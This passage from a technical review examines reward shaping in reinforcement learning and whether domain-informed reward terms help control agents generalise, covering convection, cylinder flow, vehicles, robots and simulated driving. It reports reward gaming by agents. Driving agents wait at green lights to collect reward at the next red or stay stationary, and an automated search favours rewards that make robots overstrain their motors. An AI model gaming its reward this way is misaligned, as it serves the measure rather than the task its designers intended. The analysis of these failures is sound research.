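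The rough calculation can use the potential −11·celldist/π as the heuristic h, and adding a constant to h makes no difference. The table compares keeping two cells with merging them at a steady pace. With λ = 0.9, the discount factor drops from 0.99 to 0.891 and the horizon from 100 steps to about 9.

| Discount factor | Heuristic | Return for keeping two cells | Return for merging |
|---|---|---|---|
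| 0.99 | none | 21 | 22 |
| 0.891 | none | 1.9 | 0.03 |
| 0.891 | −11·celldist/π | −8.1 | −7.7 |
| 0.891 | −celldist/π | 1.0 | −0.7 |

Without a heuristic, the shorter horizon makes the wrong choice look better. The heuristic with a factor of 11 corrects this, even though almost all of the benefit of merging lies beyond the horizon. The heuristic with a factor of 1 favours the right choice but is too small to make up for the benefit that the horizon excludes.

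Cheng and colleagues prove that the learned policy's shortfall from the best return in the original problem is exactly the sum of two parts:

shortfall = regret + bias

Regret measures how far the policy falls short of the best one in the reshaped problem. It is λ times the shortfall from the starting states, plus (1 − λ)/(1 − γ) times the average shortfall over the states that the policy visits. The second term matters because the agent has to act well along its whole path, even if it looks only a few steps ahead at each decision. When training is limited, a shorter horizon makes the regret easier to reduce.

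Bias measures the return lost by solving the reshaped problem instead of the original. It is the difference between the best returns in the original and reshaped problems, plus γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γ) times the average amount by which the heuristic h exceeds the best reshaped return in the states the policy reaches. The bias is zero if λ = 1 or if h is exact. If h is within ε of the true values, apart from a constant, the bias is at most ε·(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, the bound is 119ε, so in the worst case a small error in the heuristic can produce a large bias.

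According to the analysis, errors in the heuristic matter more in some states than in others. The heuristic should be high along the route the best policy takes. Elsewhere, it should not exceed the return the agent can actually achieve, because inflated values attract the agent. A cautious estimate is therefore safer than an optimistic one. The returns of any real policy, even a poor one, are cautious in this sense because that policy achieves them.

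Cheng and colleagues demonstrate this in a row of ten positions. The agent starts at the third, can move left or right, and cannot leave either end once it gets there. A small reward lies close by on the left, and the path to the right passes through a penalty, but with a discount factor of 0.9 the best policy is always to go right. When they halved the discount factor without adding a heuristic, the agent learned a short-sighted policy instead.

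They then tried two heuristics at λ = 0.5: the returns of an agent that moves at random and the returns of the short-sighted policy. The random agent earns less from the starting position, but its returns make the better heuristic. It sometimes wanders to the right, so its returns rise in that direction as the true values do, and HuRL found the best policy with them. The short-sighted policy's returns do not have this trend. With them, HuRL failed at λ = 0.5 and found the best policy only when λ approached 1.

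The reward in the convection studies resembles HuRL's but does not shorten the horizon. Dividing the shaped reward by 0.75 does not change the best policy, and gives the task reward plus 0.33·(1 − celldist/π). At λ = 0.97, HuRL with the heuristic above would add about the same amount, but it would also cut the discount factor to 0.96 and the horizon to about 25 steps. The April 2025 study kept a discount factor of 0.99, so its agents received the added term on top of the full long-term reward for merging, which pushes them harder towards merging than HuRL would.

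### Potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping

Cheng and colleagues tested HuRL on five simulated robots, using Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) as the learning algorithm and 30 training runs for each method. One robot arm had to reach a target and received a reward of −1 on every step until it got there. The heuristic was essentially −100 times the distance to the target. Plain SAC and SAC with potential-based shaping both struggled, while HuRL reached the best performance much faster. HuRL kept λ at 0.5, which with the task's discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of less than two steps. The distance to the target was evidently a good enough guide that HuRL didn't need to look further ahead.

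For the other four robots, which had to move through their environment, the researchers estimated the heuristic from earlier runs. HuRL generally learned faster, although the gain was small for one robot and it may have settled on a worse local optimum for another. Using the shorter horizon with a heuristic of zero was no better than SAC with the same starting policy, so a shorter horizon did not help by itself in these tasks.

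The contribution of the shorter horizon was tested in one of the four tasks, which involved a hopping robot. Performance was best at λ = 0.95, which reduced the horizon from 1,000 steps to about 20, and dropped when λ rose above 0.98. The heuristic was the same in each case, so the heuristic alone does not explain the improvement.

Overall, SAC did worse with the potential-based reward than without it. This doesn't contradict the theorem on potential-based shaping, which concerns which policy is best, not how easily an algorithm finds it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that SAC is sensitive to the scale of rewards, which potential-based shaping changes, and that SAC still had to learn over the full horizon. For the robot arm, the scale seems to be a serious problem. An arm that stays 0.2 units from its target has a potential of about −21, so it receives −1 + 0.9·(−21) + 21 = 1.1 points per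 step, while an arm resting at the target gets 0. The full returns balance this out, but an agent with poor early estimates could easily learn to stay where it is.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to potential-based shaping. The researchers tuned SAC's settings for the original reward and then tuned λ for HuRL, but did not retune the settings for the potential-based reward. A smaller potential or different learning rates might have improved its results.

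These results all measure learning speed. The robots trained and ran in the same environments. In additional tests on video games, each episode used a new level, but no levels were set aside for testing. HuRL may reduce overfitting by shortening the horizon, but these experiments could not show whether it does. The policy-counting argument does not apply directly to HuRL, because it assumes rewards that do not depend on the dynamics, and HuRL's reward depends on the next state.

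### Agents tied to one Reynolds number

In a recent example from flow control, agents worked in their training conditions and failed in others. *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Partial Differential Equations* (Botteghi, Tomasetto and Manzoni, 2026) tested agents that reduce the drag on a cylinder in a two-dimensional flow. The agent controls two jets that blow or suck fluid at the cylinder's surface, and it observes the flow velocity at 151 points around and behind the cylinder. It is rewarded for lowering the drag and penalised for creating lift.

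The Reynolds number is the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the flow, and the wake behind the cylinder becomes more complex as this number rises. The agents came from the benchmark by Becktepe and colleagues, who had trained each one with PPO or SAC at a Reynolds number of 100, 250 or 500. Botteghi and colleagues ran each agent at the other two values without retraining it. They used agents from five training runs for each algorithm and training value.

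No agent performed acceptably at a Reynolds number other than the one it was trained at. The worst results came from agents trained at 100 and run at 250 or 500. Agents trained at 500 also did poorly at the lower values, so moving to a harder problem does not fully explain the failure. Agents trained at 250 were the best compromise but still performed poorly. This matters to engineers because simulations at 250 and 500 take almost three times as long as those at 100, so training only at 100 would save a lot of computing time.

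Agents trained at each Reynolds number did well at that number, so the new conditions were controllable. But, as with the convection agents, failure in distant conditions does not prove overfitting. The agents may have learned strategies that suit one wake but not another. Each agent trained at a single Reynolds number, so its reward did not favour a strategy that would work at all three.

The same review describes a similar failure with the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard test problem for controlling chaos. An agent trained at one value of a parameter could not stabilise the system at a new value, whereas an agent trained at 19 values could. The second agent also received the parameter as an input, so its success may not be due to varied training alone.

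Other changes have caused less trouble. Becktepe and colleagues trained agents on the two-dimensional cylinder and applied the policy separately to each of eight actuators on a three-dimensional one. These agents reduced drag more than agents trained in three dimensions at the easiest and hardest difficulty levels, and about as much at the middle level. A policy trained in one setting can therefore work in another. Control near each actuator may stay much the same in three dimensions, whereas a change in Reynolds number alters the wake.

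Neither group trained cylinder agents with a domain-informed term, so the Reynolds-number failures show the problem and provide no evidence that shaping cures it.

### What has been tested directly

Experiments directly support two of the explanations. Ghosh and colleagues varied how agents handle uncertainty and measured the effect on unseen pictures and game levels. Jiang and colleagues varied the horizon and found that a long one can cause overfitting, though only in planners with small data sets or few simulations. In Cheng and colleagues' robot tasks, a shorter horizon without a heuristic brought no gain, so the effect may be weaker for agents that can keep collecting data.

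A domain-informed term may reduce overfitting by separating policies with similar training scores, by making up for missing training conditions, or by allowing a shorter horizon. These explanations are still inferences, and so is applying them to the overfitting that Straat and colleagues reported in their uninformed convection agents. One test of the horizon explanation would be to train agents at several discount factors, with and without the cell-distance term, and compare their task rewards on the 20 training flows and the 12 test flows. If a long horizon causes the overfitting, the gap between the uninformed agents' training and test rewards should shrink as the discount factor falls, even if they never learn to merge the cells.

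## Has shaping improved generalisation in other control tasks?

Several groups have trained controllers on shaped rewards and tested them in conditions absent from training. Most agents trained with extra reward terms did better in those conditions than agents trained without them, but few comparisons changed only the reward. The study most like the convection experiments used a reward term based on a vehicle's mechanical energy and had mixed results.

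### An energy term for a vehicle on slippery slopes

In *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping*, Liao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to drive a simulated electric people carrier at 15 m/s along straight roads with changing slopes and grip. The learned policy chooses targets for the vehicle's motion, and a conventional controller works out commands that pursue them within the vehicle's limits. The reward is

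shaped reward = r + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) − λ·aᵀQa

Here r is the task reward and Φ is a potential, as in potential-based shaping. Φ rises as the vehicle gets closer to completing its task and falls as it gains mechanical energy, for example by spinning about its vertical axis. The last term penalises strong control inputs a, where the matrix Q weights the inputs and λ sets the size of the penalty. The potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but the penalty shifts it towards gentler control by design.

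An engineer has to supply the energy formula, but it can be incomplete. The researchers compared three versions, with approximation errors of 10%, 15% and 30%, with plain SAC. They trained the agents on 1,000-metre roads and tested them on a different 300-metre road, with gradients of up to 20° and sideways slopes of up to 15°. Grip on the test road ranged from roughly that of ice to that of dry tarmac.

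| On the test road | Plain SAC | Energy model, 30% error | 15% error | 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed error (m/s) | 2.90 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 2.51 |
| Largest sideslip angle | 1.03° | 0.82° | 0.52° | 0.30° |
| Largest yaw rate (°/s) | 3.24 | 2.71 | 1.18 | 0.51 |

Sideslip is the angle between the direction the vehicle points and the direction it moves, and the yaw rate is how fast it turns about its vertical axis. Every energy model beat plain SAC on all three measures. Stability improved as the model became more accurate, but speed control did not follow this pattern. With the most accurate model, the speed error was 2.51 m/s, which is a sixth of the target speed and almost as large as with no model.

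Liao and colleagues explain that the most accurate model includes extra terms, such as the energy of pitching and rolling, which conflict with holding the target speed. This is odd because, by the theorem on potential-based shaping, a more detailed Φ should not change which policy is best. The agent may have failed to find the best policy for its reward, or the episodes may have ended with some of the potential uncancelled. The size of the control penalty is also unclear, because the paper gives λ as 0.20 in one place and 0.01 in another.

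The experiment supports the claim that the shaped agents drove better on an unfamiliar road. Without the same speed and stability measurements on the training roads, however, it does not show that the generalisation gap narrowed. Plain SAC may have driven just as badly on those roads. The training returns cannot replace these measurements because they probably include the shaping. Agents that have learned nothing should drive about equally badly, yet at the start of training the agents with an energy term scored about −40 and plain SAC about −130. The energy term's own contribution is also unknown, because none of the vehicle agents had the control penalty without the energy term.

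Liao and colleagues also tried their method on four standard simulated tasks, where each agent ran under the conditions it had trained in. SAC improved on all four, and its average return with Ant, a four-legged robot, rose from 3,157 to 4,183. But PPO's return fell slightly with a one-legged hopping robot, from 1,621 to 1,568. DDPG, an older algorithm that explores only by adding noise to its chosen actions, fell from 610 to 456 on Ant. Liao and colleagues suggest that the control penalty discouraged the large movements DDPG needed for exploration. In planning puzzles, *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning* (Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit for PPO, which solved 41.6% of the problems with potential-based shaping and 40.4% with a reward only at the end. These results concern learning, and they show that the same kind of reward term can help one algorithm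 and hinder another.

### A bonus based on learned physics

Physical knowledge can also guide exploration. In *Multi-Horizon Future Discovery for Physics-Informed Exploration* (2026), an agent learns a model of its surroundings whose variables behave like positions and momenta, and a function that acts as energy. The designer supplies the general form of mechanics, and the agent learns the details from data. The agent gets a bonus for reaching future states that the model does not yet represent well. This bonus grows with the change in learned energy along the way, up to a fixed limit.

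The researchers trained SAC agents on three simulated robots: a walker, a hopper and a running "cheetah". They then ran the finished policies with 1.5 times the gravity, twice the friction, 1.5 times the mass or twice the damping. They measured retention, the return under the changed physics divided by the return under the original physics. Averaged over all robots and changes, retention was 82.3% with the new bonus. With three other exploration bonuses, none based on physics, it was 80.6%, 72.5% and 69.4%.

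The lead over the best competitor is only 1.7 percentage points, from four training runs per method, so it could easily be due to chance. Every agent in this test also had some exploration bonus, so it is unclear whether any of them retained more than an uninformed agent would have. When the researchers removed the energy part of the bonus in a separate experiment, the walker's average return fell from 814 to 719, but they measured this only under the original physics. The drop is evidence that the energy part helps learning, but it doesn't show whether that part affects retention.

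Like the generalisation gap, retention can favour a poor controller. An agent that drops from 100 to 90 retains 90% of its performance, more than the 80% retained by an agent that drops from 800 to 640.

### An expert's plan as reward and as guidance

*Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control* (2025) presents Goal-Conditioned Reward Shaping, a method that gives an agent domain knowledge through both its observations and its reward. An expert supplies a simplified model of each task. For a maze, this could be a map of rooms and doors that leaves out the agent's exact position and speed. A planner solves the simplified task and calculates V, the best return available from each room.

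The method uses the solution twice. First, it provides a potential for shaping:

Φ(x) = V(φ(x))

where x is the exact state and φ(x) is the corresponding state in the simplified model, such as the room the agent is in. Second, the planner chooses the next subgoal, such as the room to enter, and the policy receives it as an input. The policy's job is then to work out the detailed movements that lead to the subgoal.

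Suppose four rooms in a row have values of 0.73, 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00, with the goal in the last one. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving from the second room to the third gives a shaping reward of 0.99·0.90 − 0.81 ≈ 0.08. A step within the second room gives 0.99·0.81 − 0.81 ≈ −0.01, whether or not it brings the agent closer to the door. A finer map gives more frequent guidance but takes more work to write and solve.

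The plan provides both shaping and subgoals to help the policy adapt to new tasks. Shaping stops when training ends, so it can help only through what the policy has learned. Subgoals remain available, because the expert's model already covers tasks that are new to the policy. The planner can solve the simplified version of such a task and give the policy a new subgoal.

The shaping is meant to make training easier, since the agent otherwise receives a reward only when it completes a long task. To find out whether the shaping also helps on new tasks, researchers would have to test an agent with the same shaping but no subgoals.

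The convection agents had only the shaping, a cell-distance term that guided them during training but not during the tests. An equivalent of the full method would tell the agent at every step where to move each cell. Such an agent might cope better with a new Rayleigh number, but its success would not be evidence for shaping.

### Searching for a reward that generalises

Researchers can search for a reward term that improves performance in other conditions, rather than write one from knowledge of the problem. Usaratniwart and colleagues do this in Generalization via Evolutionary Reward Shaping (GERS). The method is intended for cases where a developer can get a score from other environments but no detailed data. For example, a company might test a security program on a private copy of its network and report only the program's score.

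In GERS, the agent trains on

shaped reward = r + ⟨ν, φ(s, a)⟩

where φ(s, a) is a list of everything the agent observes and every component of its action, all rescaled to comparable sizes. The vector ν contains one weight for each item, and the angle brackets mean that the program multiplies each item by its weight and adds up the results. A positive weight on a robot's height, for instance, would reward it for standing tall. The weights can be anything from −5 to 5.

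The procedure has five steps:

1. PPO trains a policy for 30 million steps in one standard environment, using only the task reward. This policy is also the baseline in the final comparison.
2. A search algorithm called CMA-ES draws 60 candidate vectors ν at random from a bell-shaped distribution.
3. For each candidate, PPO continues training a copy of the current policy for 81,920 steps on the corresponding shaped reward, still in the standard environment.
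4. Each of the 60 resulting policies runs four times in each of 25 validation environments. Its average task reward there is the candidate's score.
5. CMA-ES moves and reshapes its distribution towards the candidates with high scores. The policy with the highest score becomes the starting point for the next round.

The search runs for up to 100 rounds. PPO never trains on observations or actions from the validation environments, which affect the result only through their scores.

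The researchers tested this on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum on a cart, and moving a one-legged Hopper, a two-legged HalfCheetah and a four-legged Ant. They created the validation environments by multiplying the robot's torso mass and the floor's friction by factors between 0.1 and 3. For the pendulum, they varied gravity instead of friction. The final test used 100 new environments from the same range. They also trained a third kind of agent by domain randomisation on the 25 validation environments and the standard one.

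The table gives the average test return and its standard deviation over five trials.

| Task | Plain PPO | Domain randomisation | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 ± 83 | 907 ± 39 | 927 ± 49 |
| Hopper | 622 ± 125 | 1,260 ± 298 | 1,674 ± 177 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 ± 1,462 | 4,956 ± 1,759 | 3,992 ± 619 |
| Ant | 2,155 ± 456 | 2,741 ± 511 | 2,566 ± 373 |

GERS had a higher average than plain PPO on all four tasks, with margins ranging from 19% on Ant to 169% on Hopper. The researchers also report that GERS agents performed about as well in the test environments as in training, whereas plain PPO performed much worse in the test environments. GERS and domain randomisation each outperformed the other on two tasks.

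None of the differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but no result could have been with so few trials. The researchers made eight rank-based comparisons, so they required a p-value below 0.05/8 = 0.00625. With five trials per method, the ten ranks can be divided between the two methods in 252 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252 ≈ 0.0079. The comparisons with plain PPO on the pendulum and Hopper produced exactly this value, because every GERS trial beat every PPO trial. Six trials per method could have been enough to get below the threshold.

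The researchers also mapped performance on a grid that varied each of the two physical parameters from 0.1 to 4.5 times its normal value. When only one parameter exceeded the validation limit of 3 times normal, the GERS agents generally still performed well. When both did, their returns dropped sharply. The main test therefore measures interpolation within the range used to guide the search, and the agents extrapolated beyond it only to a limited extent.

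### How much did the reward contribute to GERS?

The search used about 490 million training steps (100 × 60 × 81,920) on top of the original 30 million, but most of these went into policies that were discarded. The final policy was trained for at most about 38 million steps, the original 30 million plus 81,920 from each round. Longer training is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, and the researchers note that plain PPO had already levelled off in the standard environment.

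Selection is a much stronger rival explanation, and Usaratniwart and colleagues raise it too. Suppose every ν were zero, so that all 60 copies trained on the task reward. The copies would still differ because PPO's training involves chance, and the one with the highest validation score would advance to the next round. If their scores followed a bell curve, the best of 60 would on average be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. Some of that lead would be luck in the validation runs, but any real improvement would carry over to the next round. On Hopper, a lasting gain of about 10 points per round would account for the whole difference between plain PPO and GERS after 100 rounds.

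GERS could use the results of up to 600,000 validation episodes, while the baseline had no comparable help. The baseline's test performance rose early in training and then stalled or became unstable, so choosing an earlier version by validation score might have improved it. A control would run the same search with the reward left unchanged, which the researchers recommend as future work. Any advantage GERS kept over that control would come from the shaping.

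The search also did not settle on a particular reward, as its distribution of candidates was still wide at the end. The researchers suspect that 81,920 steps were too few to judge a reward accurately. The final policy had trained on a different reward in each round, so its success does not show that a new agent trained only on the final weights would generalise well. The changing rewards may have helped by pushing PPO out of one strategy after another. That would be an effect of shaping, but quite different from the effect of a fixed domain-informed term.

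Even if the control experiment favoured GERS, it would be evidence about shaping, not domain knowledge. The list φ(s, a) contains the same kind of items for every robot. A weighted sum of them cannot express even a penalty on effort, because a weight that penalises pushing a joint hard in one direction rewards pushing it hard in the other. It also could not express the distance between convection cells, which requires finding peaks in the flow. The knowledge about the problem came mainly from the choice of validation environments, which gave the search information about the changes in physics the robot might face.

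### Comparisons that changed more than the reward

A language model can supply domain knowledge that an engineer would otherwise have to write down. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) used one to prepare robots for the move from simulation to the real world. The language model receives the simulator's code and a description of the task, and writes several reward functions as computer programs. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each. The language model then receives the policies' scores and statistics on each part of the reward, and writes improved reward functions.

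The instructions also call for terms that encourage safe behaviour, such as smooth movement. Without them, the process tends to favour rewards that lead a robot to overstrain its motors, because this can raise its score in simulation, even though it may fail on a real machine. The safety terms can therefore lower the simulated score but improve performance on the real robot, which is how a domain-informed term would reduce overfitting to a simulator.

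A second stage prepares the robot for uncertain physics. The program tests the best policy in simulation, changing one parameter at a time, such as friction, and records the range in which the policy still works. The language model uses these ranges to select which parameters to vary and by how much. The program then trains the final policies by reinforcement learning in simulations that vary those parameters at random, a method called domain randomisation.

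On real terrain, a four-legged robot trained in this way walked 34% faster and 20% farther than one trained with a human-designed set-up. For a robot hand, the best policy rotated a cube nearly 300% more times than the human-developed one. The method also produced a policy that kept the four-legged robot balanced on a yoga ball for minutes, a task with no earlier set-up to compare against.

These tests use real conditions that were new to the policies, but they do not isolate the effect of the reward, because the two set-ups differ in both reward and domain randomisation. The human-designed set-up also has a hand-designed reward, so the comparison is between two informed rewards, with no uninformed agent. Ma and colleagues kept several final policies because they could not tell in simulation which would work best, and the cube figure is for the best of them. The results are good evidence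 for the procedure as a whole, but weaker evidence for its reward terms.

Designers of traffic-signal controllers want to reduce vehicles' average travel time, but many learned controllers get a reward based on "pressure", an idea from traffic engineering that compares how full the lanes are before and after a junction. If an incoming lane holds 18 cars of a possible 20 and the outgoing lane holds 6 of 20, the pressure is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. *GeneraLight* (2020) adds up the absolute pressures of all the movements through a junction and uses the negative of the total as the reward. Minimising pressure spreads vehicles more evenly and can reduce their average travel time.

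*HumanLight* (2023) attributes the good generalisation of an earlier controller, MPLight, to both its pressure-based design and its sharing of one set of network weights between junctions, without separating the two effects. *GeneraLight* uses the pressure reward throughout and seeks better generalisation through meta-learning, which trains an agent to adapt quickly to new traffic. Cabrejas Egea (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, warns against attributing differences in results between papers to the choice of reward, because the studies differ in too many other respects.

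### Using a reward again in a new setting

If a designer can retrain the agent in the new conditions, the reward itself has to generalise. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied this for inverse reinforcement learning, in which rewards are learned from demonstrations. Many such methods give high rewards to states that the expert visited and low rewards elsewhere. BC-IRL instead uses PPO to improve a policy on the current reward, compares the policy's actions with the expert's, and adjusts the reward so that the next policy will match the expert's actions better.

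A learned reward can overfit the demonstrations. In one simple task, an agent has to reach the centre of a square, and the demonstrations start from the four corners. An older method, AIRL, learned a reward that was high along the four demonstrated paths, which form an X, and about equally low everywhere else. An agent that started between the paths got little guidance. BC-IRL learned a reward that rose towards the centre from every direction. From new starting positions, its agents ended 0.04 from the goal on average, compared with 0.53 for AIRL. After three times as much training, an AIRL agent ended 0.08 away, so the main problem with its reward was slow learning.

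The researchers then used a robot arm that has to bring its hand within 10 cm of a goal. The demonstrations had goals inside a cube with 20 cm sides, and the tests used larger cubes. The table shows the success rates. For the first two columns of results, the researchers used the learned reward to train a new policy in the test setting. For the last column, they ran the original policy there without further training.

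| Side of the test cube | New policy, BC-IRL reward | New policy, AIRL reward | Original BC-IRL policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| 0.40 m | 100% | 94% | 70% |
| 0.55 m | 76% | 34% | 48% |

The largest cube has about 21 times the volume of the training cube. Rewards learned by BC-IRL were still useful there, and training a new policy with them worked better than reusing the old one. However, the new policies had a million steps of training in the test setting, so their success is not evidence that a shaped reward produces policies that generalise.

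Szot and colleagues also compared their learned reward with two written by hand, in a version of the square with an obstacle and new starting positions. A reward given only for reaching the goal did not bring the agent any closer to it. A reward for each reduction in the distance to the goal did better than the learned one. This reward is essentially potential-based shaping with Φ equal to minus the distance. It works from any starting position because the designer knows what counts as progress everywhere in the square, whereas BC-IRL has to infer it from examples.

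Unlike the robot-arm results, the convection results favour reusing the policy over retraining with the same reward. At a Rayleigh number of 10⁶, the policy trained with the domain-informed reward at 10⁵ did better than one trained with that reward at 10⁶. Turbulence apparently makes merging harder to discover, whereas moving a goal a little farther away does not make a robot arm's task much harder to learn. When the new conditions are harder to learn in, it can be better to train with the informative reward in easier conditions and transfer the policy.

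## When does domain knowledge in the reward do harm?

A domain-informed reward term does harm when an agent can collect the extra reward without doing the task well. In the clearest case, *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) compared a detailed hand-built reward for simulated driving with a much simpler one. The detailed reward produced better drivers when PPO trained on small batches of experience, but useless ones when the batches were four times as large. Studies of other tasks show that a hand-tuned reward can work with one learning algorithm and fail with another, or describe the task correctly in one layout but not in another.

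### Two rewards for driving

The detailed reward belongs to Roach, a driving agent. Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, trained it with PPO in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The agent sees the road from above and sets the steering and acceleration ten times a second. Its reward at each step is the sum of five terms:

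| Term | Reward |
|---|---|
| Speed | 1 − (difference from the desired speed, in m/s)/6 |
| Position | −0.5 for each metre from the centre of the planned lane |
| Heading | −1 for each radian away from the lane's direction |
| Steering | −0.1 if the steering changes noticeably |
| End of episode | −1 for leaving the route or standing still for 90 seconds; −1 minus the speed for a crash, a red light or a stop sign |

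The desired speed is 6 m/s on a clear road and falls to 0 as the car approaches an obstacle or a red light. Hand-written rules taken from CARLA's built-in automatic driver determine what counts as an obstacle.

Jaeger and colleagues wanted a reward that specifies what to achieve and leaves the method to the agent:

reward = RC · p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that step. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that drops below 1 when the car breaks a minor rule, such as the speed limit. A serious infraction ends the episode, and T is an additional penalty of 1 for crashing or running a red light. If the car drives at 34 km/h in a 30 km/h zone on a one-kilometre route, it covers 0.094% of the route in one step. Exceeding the limit by 4 km/h halves the reward, and exceeding two of six comfort limits multiplies it by 0.83, leaving a reward of 0.039.

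This reward still contains plenty of knowledge about driving, including lane centres, safe distances and comfortable acceleration. The comparison is therefore between two informed rewards. In the simpler one, this knowledge can only reduce the reward for progress, so a car that makes no progress earns nothing for being well positioned.

### The ranking reversed with larger batches

The researchers tested the agents on 36 routes of one to two kilometres, each with 5 to 21 staged hazards. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction, so a perfect driver scores 100. The table gives means and standard deviations over five training runs. The mini-batch size is the number of steps of experience PPO averages over in each network update.

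| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's detailed reward | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger mini-batch, agents trained on the detailed reward stood still on many routes. Jaeger and colleagues call this a local optimum caused by competing reward terms. Under the detailed reward, a stationary car in the middle of a clear lane earns 0 per step. If it sets off at 3 m/s before it has learned to steer, drifts 1.5 metres off centre, points 0.3 radians the wrong way and jerks the wheel, it earns 0.5 − 0.75 − 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.65. It cannot learn to steer first, because steering does nothing in a stationary car. With the route-completion reward, the car earns something for its first metres forward even if it drives them badly, and on a one-kilometre route a crash loses only as much reward as ten metres of clean driving earns.

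Jaeger and colleagues suggest that a larger mini-batch smooths the updates by averaging over more experience, which leaves less noise to help the agent escape a trap. Slow learning may be part of the explanation. Training stayed at 10 million steps, so quadrupling the batch cut the number of updates to a quarter. By the end, the agents with the detailed reward had started to accelerate but could not yet steer, and longer training might have helped them. But the agents with the simpler reward improved despite the same cut in updates.

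Large mini-batches are useful because they allow many simulators to run in parallel. The researchers went on to train with the simpler reward for 300 million steps and a mini-batch of 16,384, and the driving score reached 64. A nearly identical agent with 10 million steps and a mini-batch of 1,024 scored 31. (This is lower than the 38 above because the agent now saw a larger area in less detail, which made learning harder at first.)

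The gain from 31 to 64 shows that the simpler reward works at scale, but Jaeger and colleagues report no run of the detailed reward with 300 million steps, so we can't tell how it would have done. Their main comparison, 64 against 22 for Roach, also doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because their training used 30 times as much data as Roach's and different PPO settings.

### Cautious rules and green lights

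Jaeger and colleagues also argue that hand-written rules limit performance, because the agent gets the most reward by following them, even where they are wrong. Zhang and colleagues had already found examples in their own agent. On multi-lane roads it braked for cars in neighbouring lanes, because the rules had treated those cars as obstacles during training. It also tended to crash after right turns, because the obstacle detector covered only a narrow sector ahead and missed vehicles and pedestrians on the right.

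Hand-written rules in the reward limit a controller's performance less than this may suggest. In the original tests, Roach drove better than the automatic driver whose obstacle rules it had learned from, because the rules set only Roach's desired speed. The highest score in Jaeger and colleagues' own comparison, 73, went to a planner made entirely of hand-written rules, although that planner receives information about the staged hazards that a real car would not have.

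Some agents trained on Roach's reward also learned to wait at green lights. At a red light the desired speed is 0, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward of 1 per step with no risk of crashing. If the car waits through the green light instead of driving on, it can earn this reward again at the next red.

Suppose the light is green for 5 seconds and red for 30. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a car that stays put from the start of the green phase can expect a return of about 59. A flawless driver would get 100, but a beginner who averages 0.5 per step would get only 50, even without crashes. Waiting is the better choice until the agent can average more than 0.59 per step by driving. The penalty for standing still for 90 seconds has little effect because discounting reduces it to about 0.01% of its value.

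Jaeger and colleagues observed the waiting after about 2 million training steps. Many agents eventually stopped waiting, but a trace of the behaviour remained. In one example, a fully trained agent slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light, presumably to improve its chances of catching the next red, and sped up again after passing the light.

These failures appeared in the towns where the agents had trained. The benchmark allows training in the test towns, and Jaeger and colleagues did not test generalisation to new ones. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) lists generalisation to new towns among the open problems of CARLA research. The driving results are therefore evidence about which strategies agents learn and how training scales, but they do not show that a simpler reward works better in unseen conditions.

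### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

The reversal in driving came from a single training setting. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) systematically examined this kind of dependence on training settings in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They call it overfitting, meaning that a reward is fitted to the learning algorithm and its settings, rather than a policy to its training conditions.

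They used a version of the grid world from Singh and colleagues' experiments, in which an animal must drink before it can eat and its score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. Each reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each of 5,196 reward functions for 2,000 episodes of 200 steps. They repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates, and ranked the reward functions by the animals' scores over all of training.

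The rankings of reward functions at different discount factors were almost unrelated. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and no higher than 0.12 for any pair of settings. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.07 means that a reward function that beats another at one discount factor also beats it at the other only 53.5% of the time. With one reward function, the animal spent about 94,000 of 400,000 possible steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but about 12,600 at 0.99.

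Some of this disagreement probably comes from poor reward functions. The researchers removed only those that obviously described the wrong task, and changing the discount factor can alter which behaviour a badly designed reward favours. A second experiment used 107 reward functions written by human experts, all of which described the task correctly at least in easy layouts. Across four learning algorithms, τ ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. For PPO, the best of the 107 was the plain task reward.

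The experts were 30 people with research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. All the available algorithms could learn from the task reward alone, yet 97% of the experts shaped it.

Of the 22 experts who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was correct in easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted by the researchers' definition: an earlier attempt beat the submitted one by at least 4 steps per 200-step episode with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is generous, because the margin is small and several earlier attempts and three algorithms give many chances to find one. Some cases were extreme, though. One participant discarded a reward function that scored 138,092 with one of the algorithms and submitted another that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

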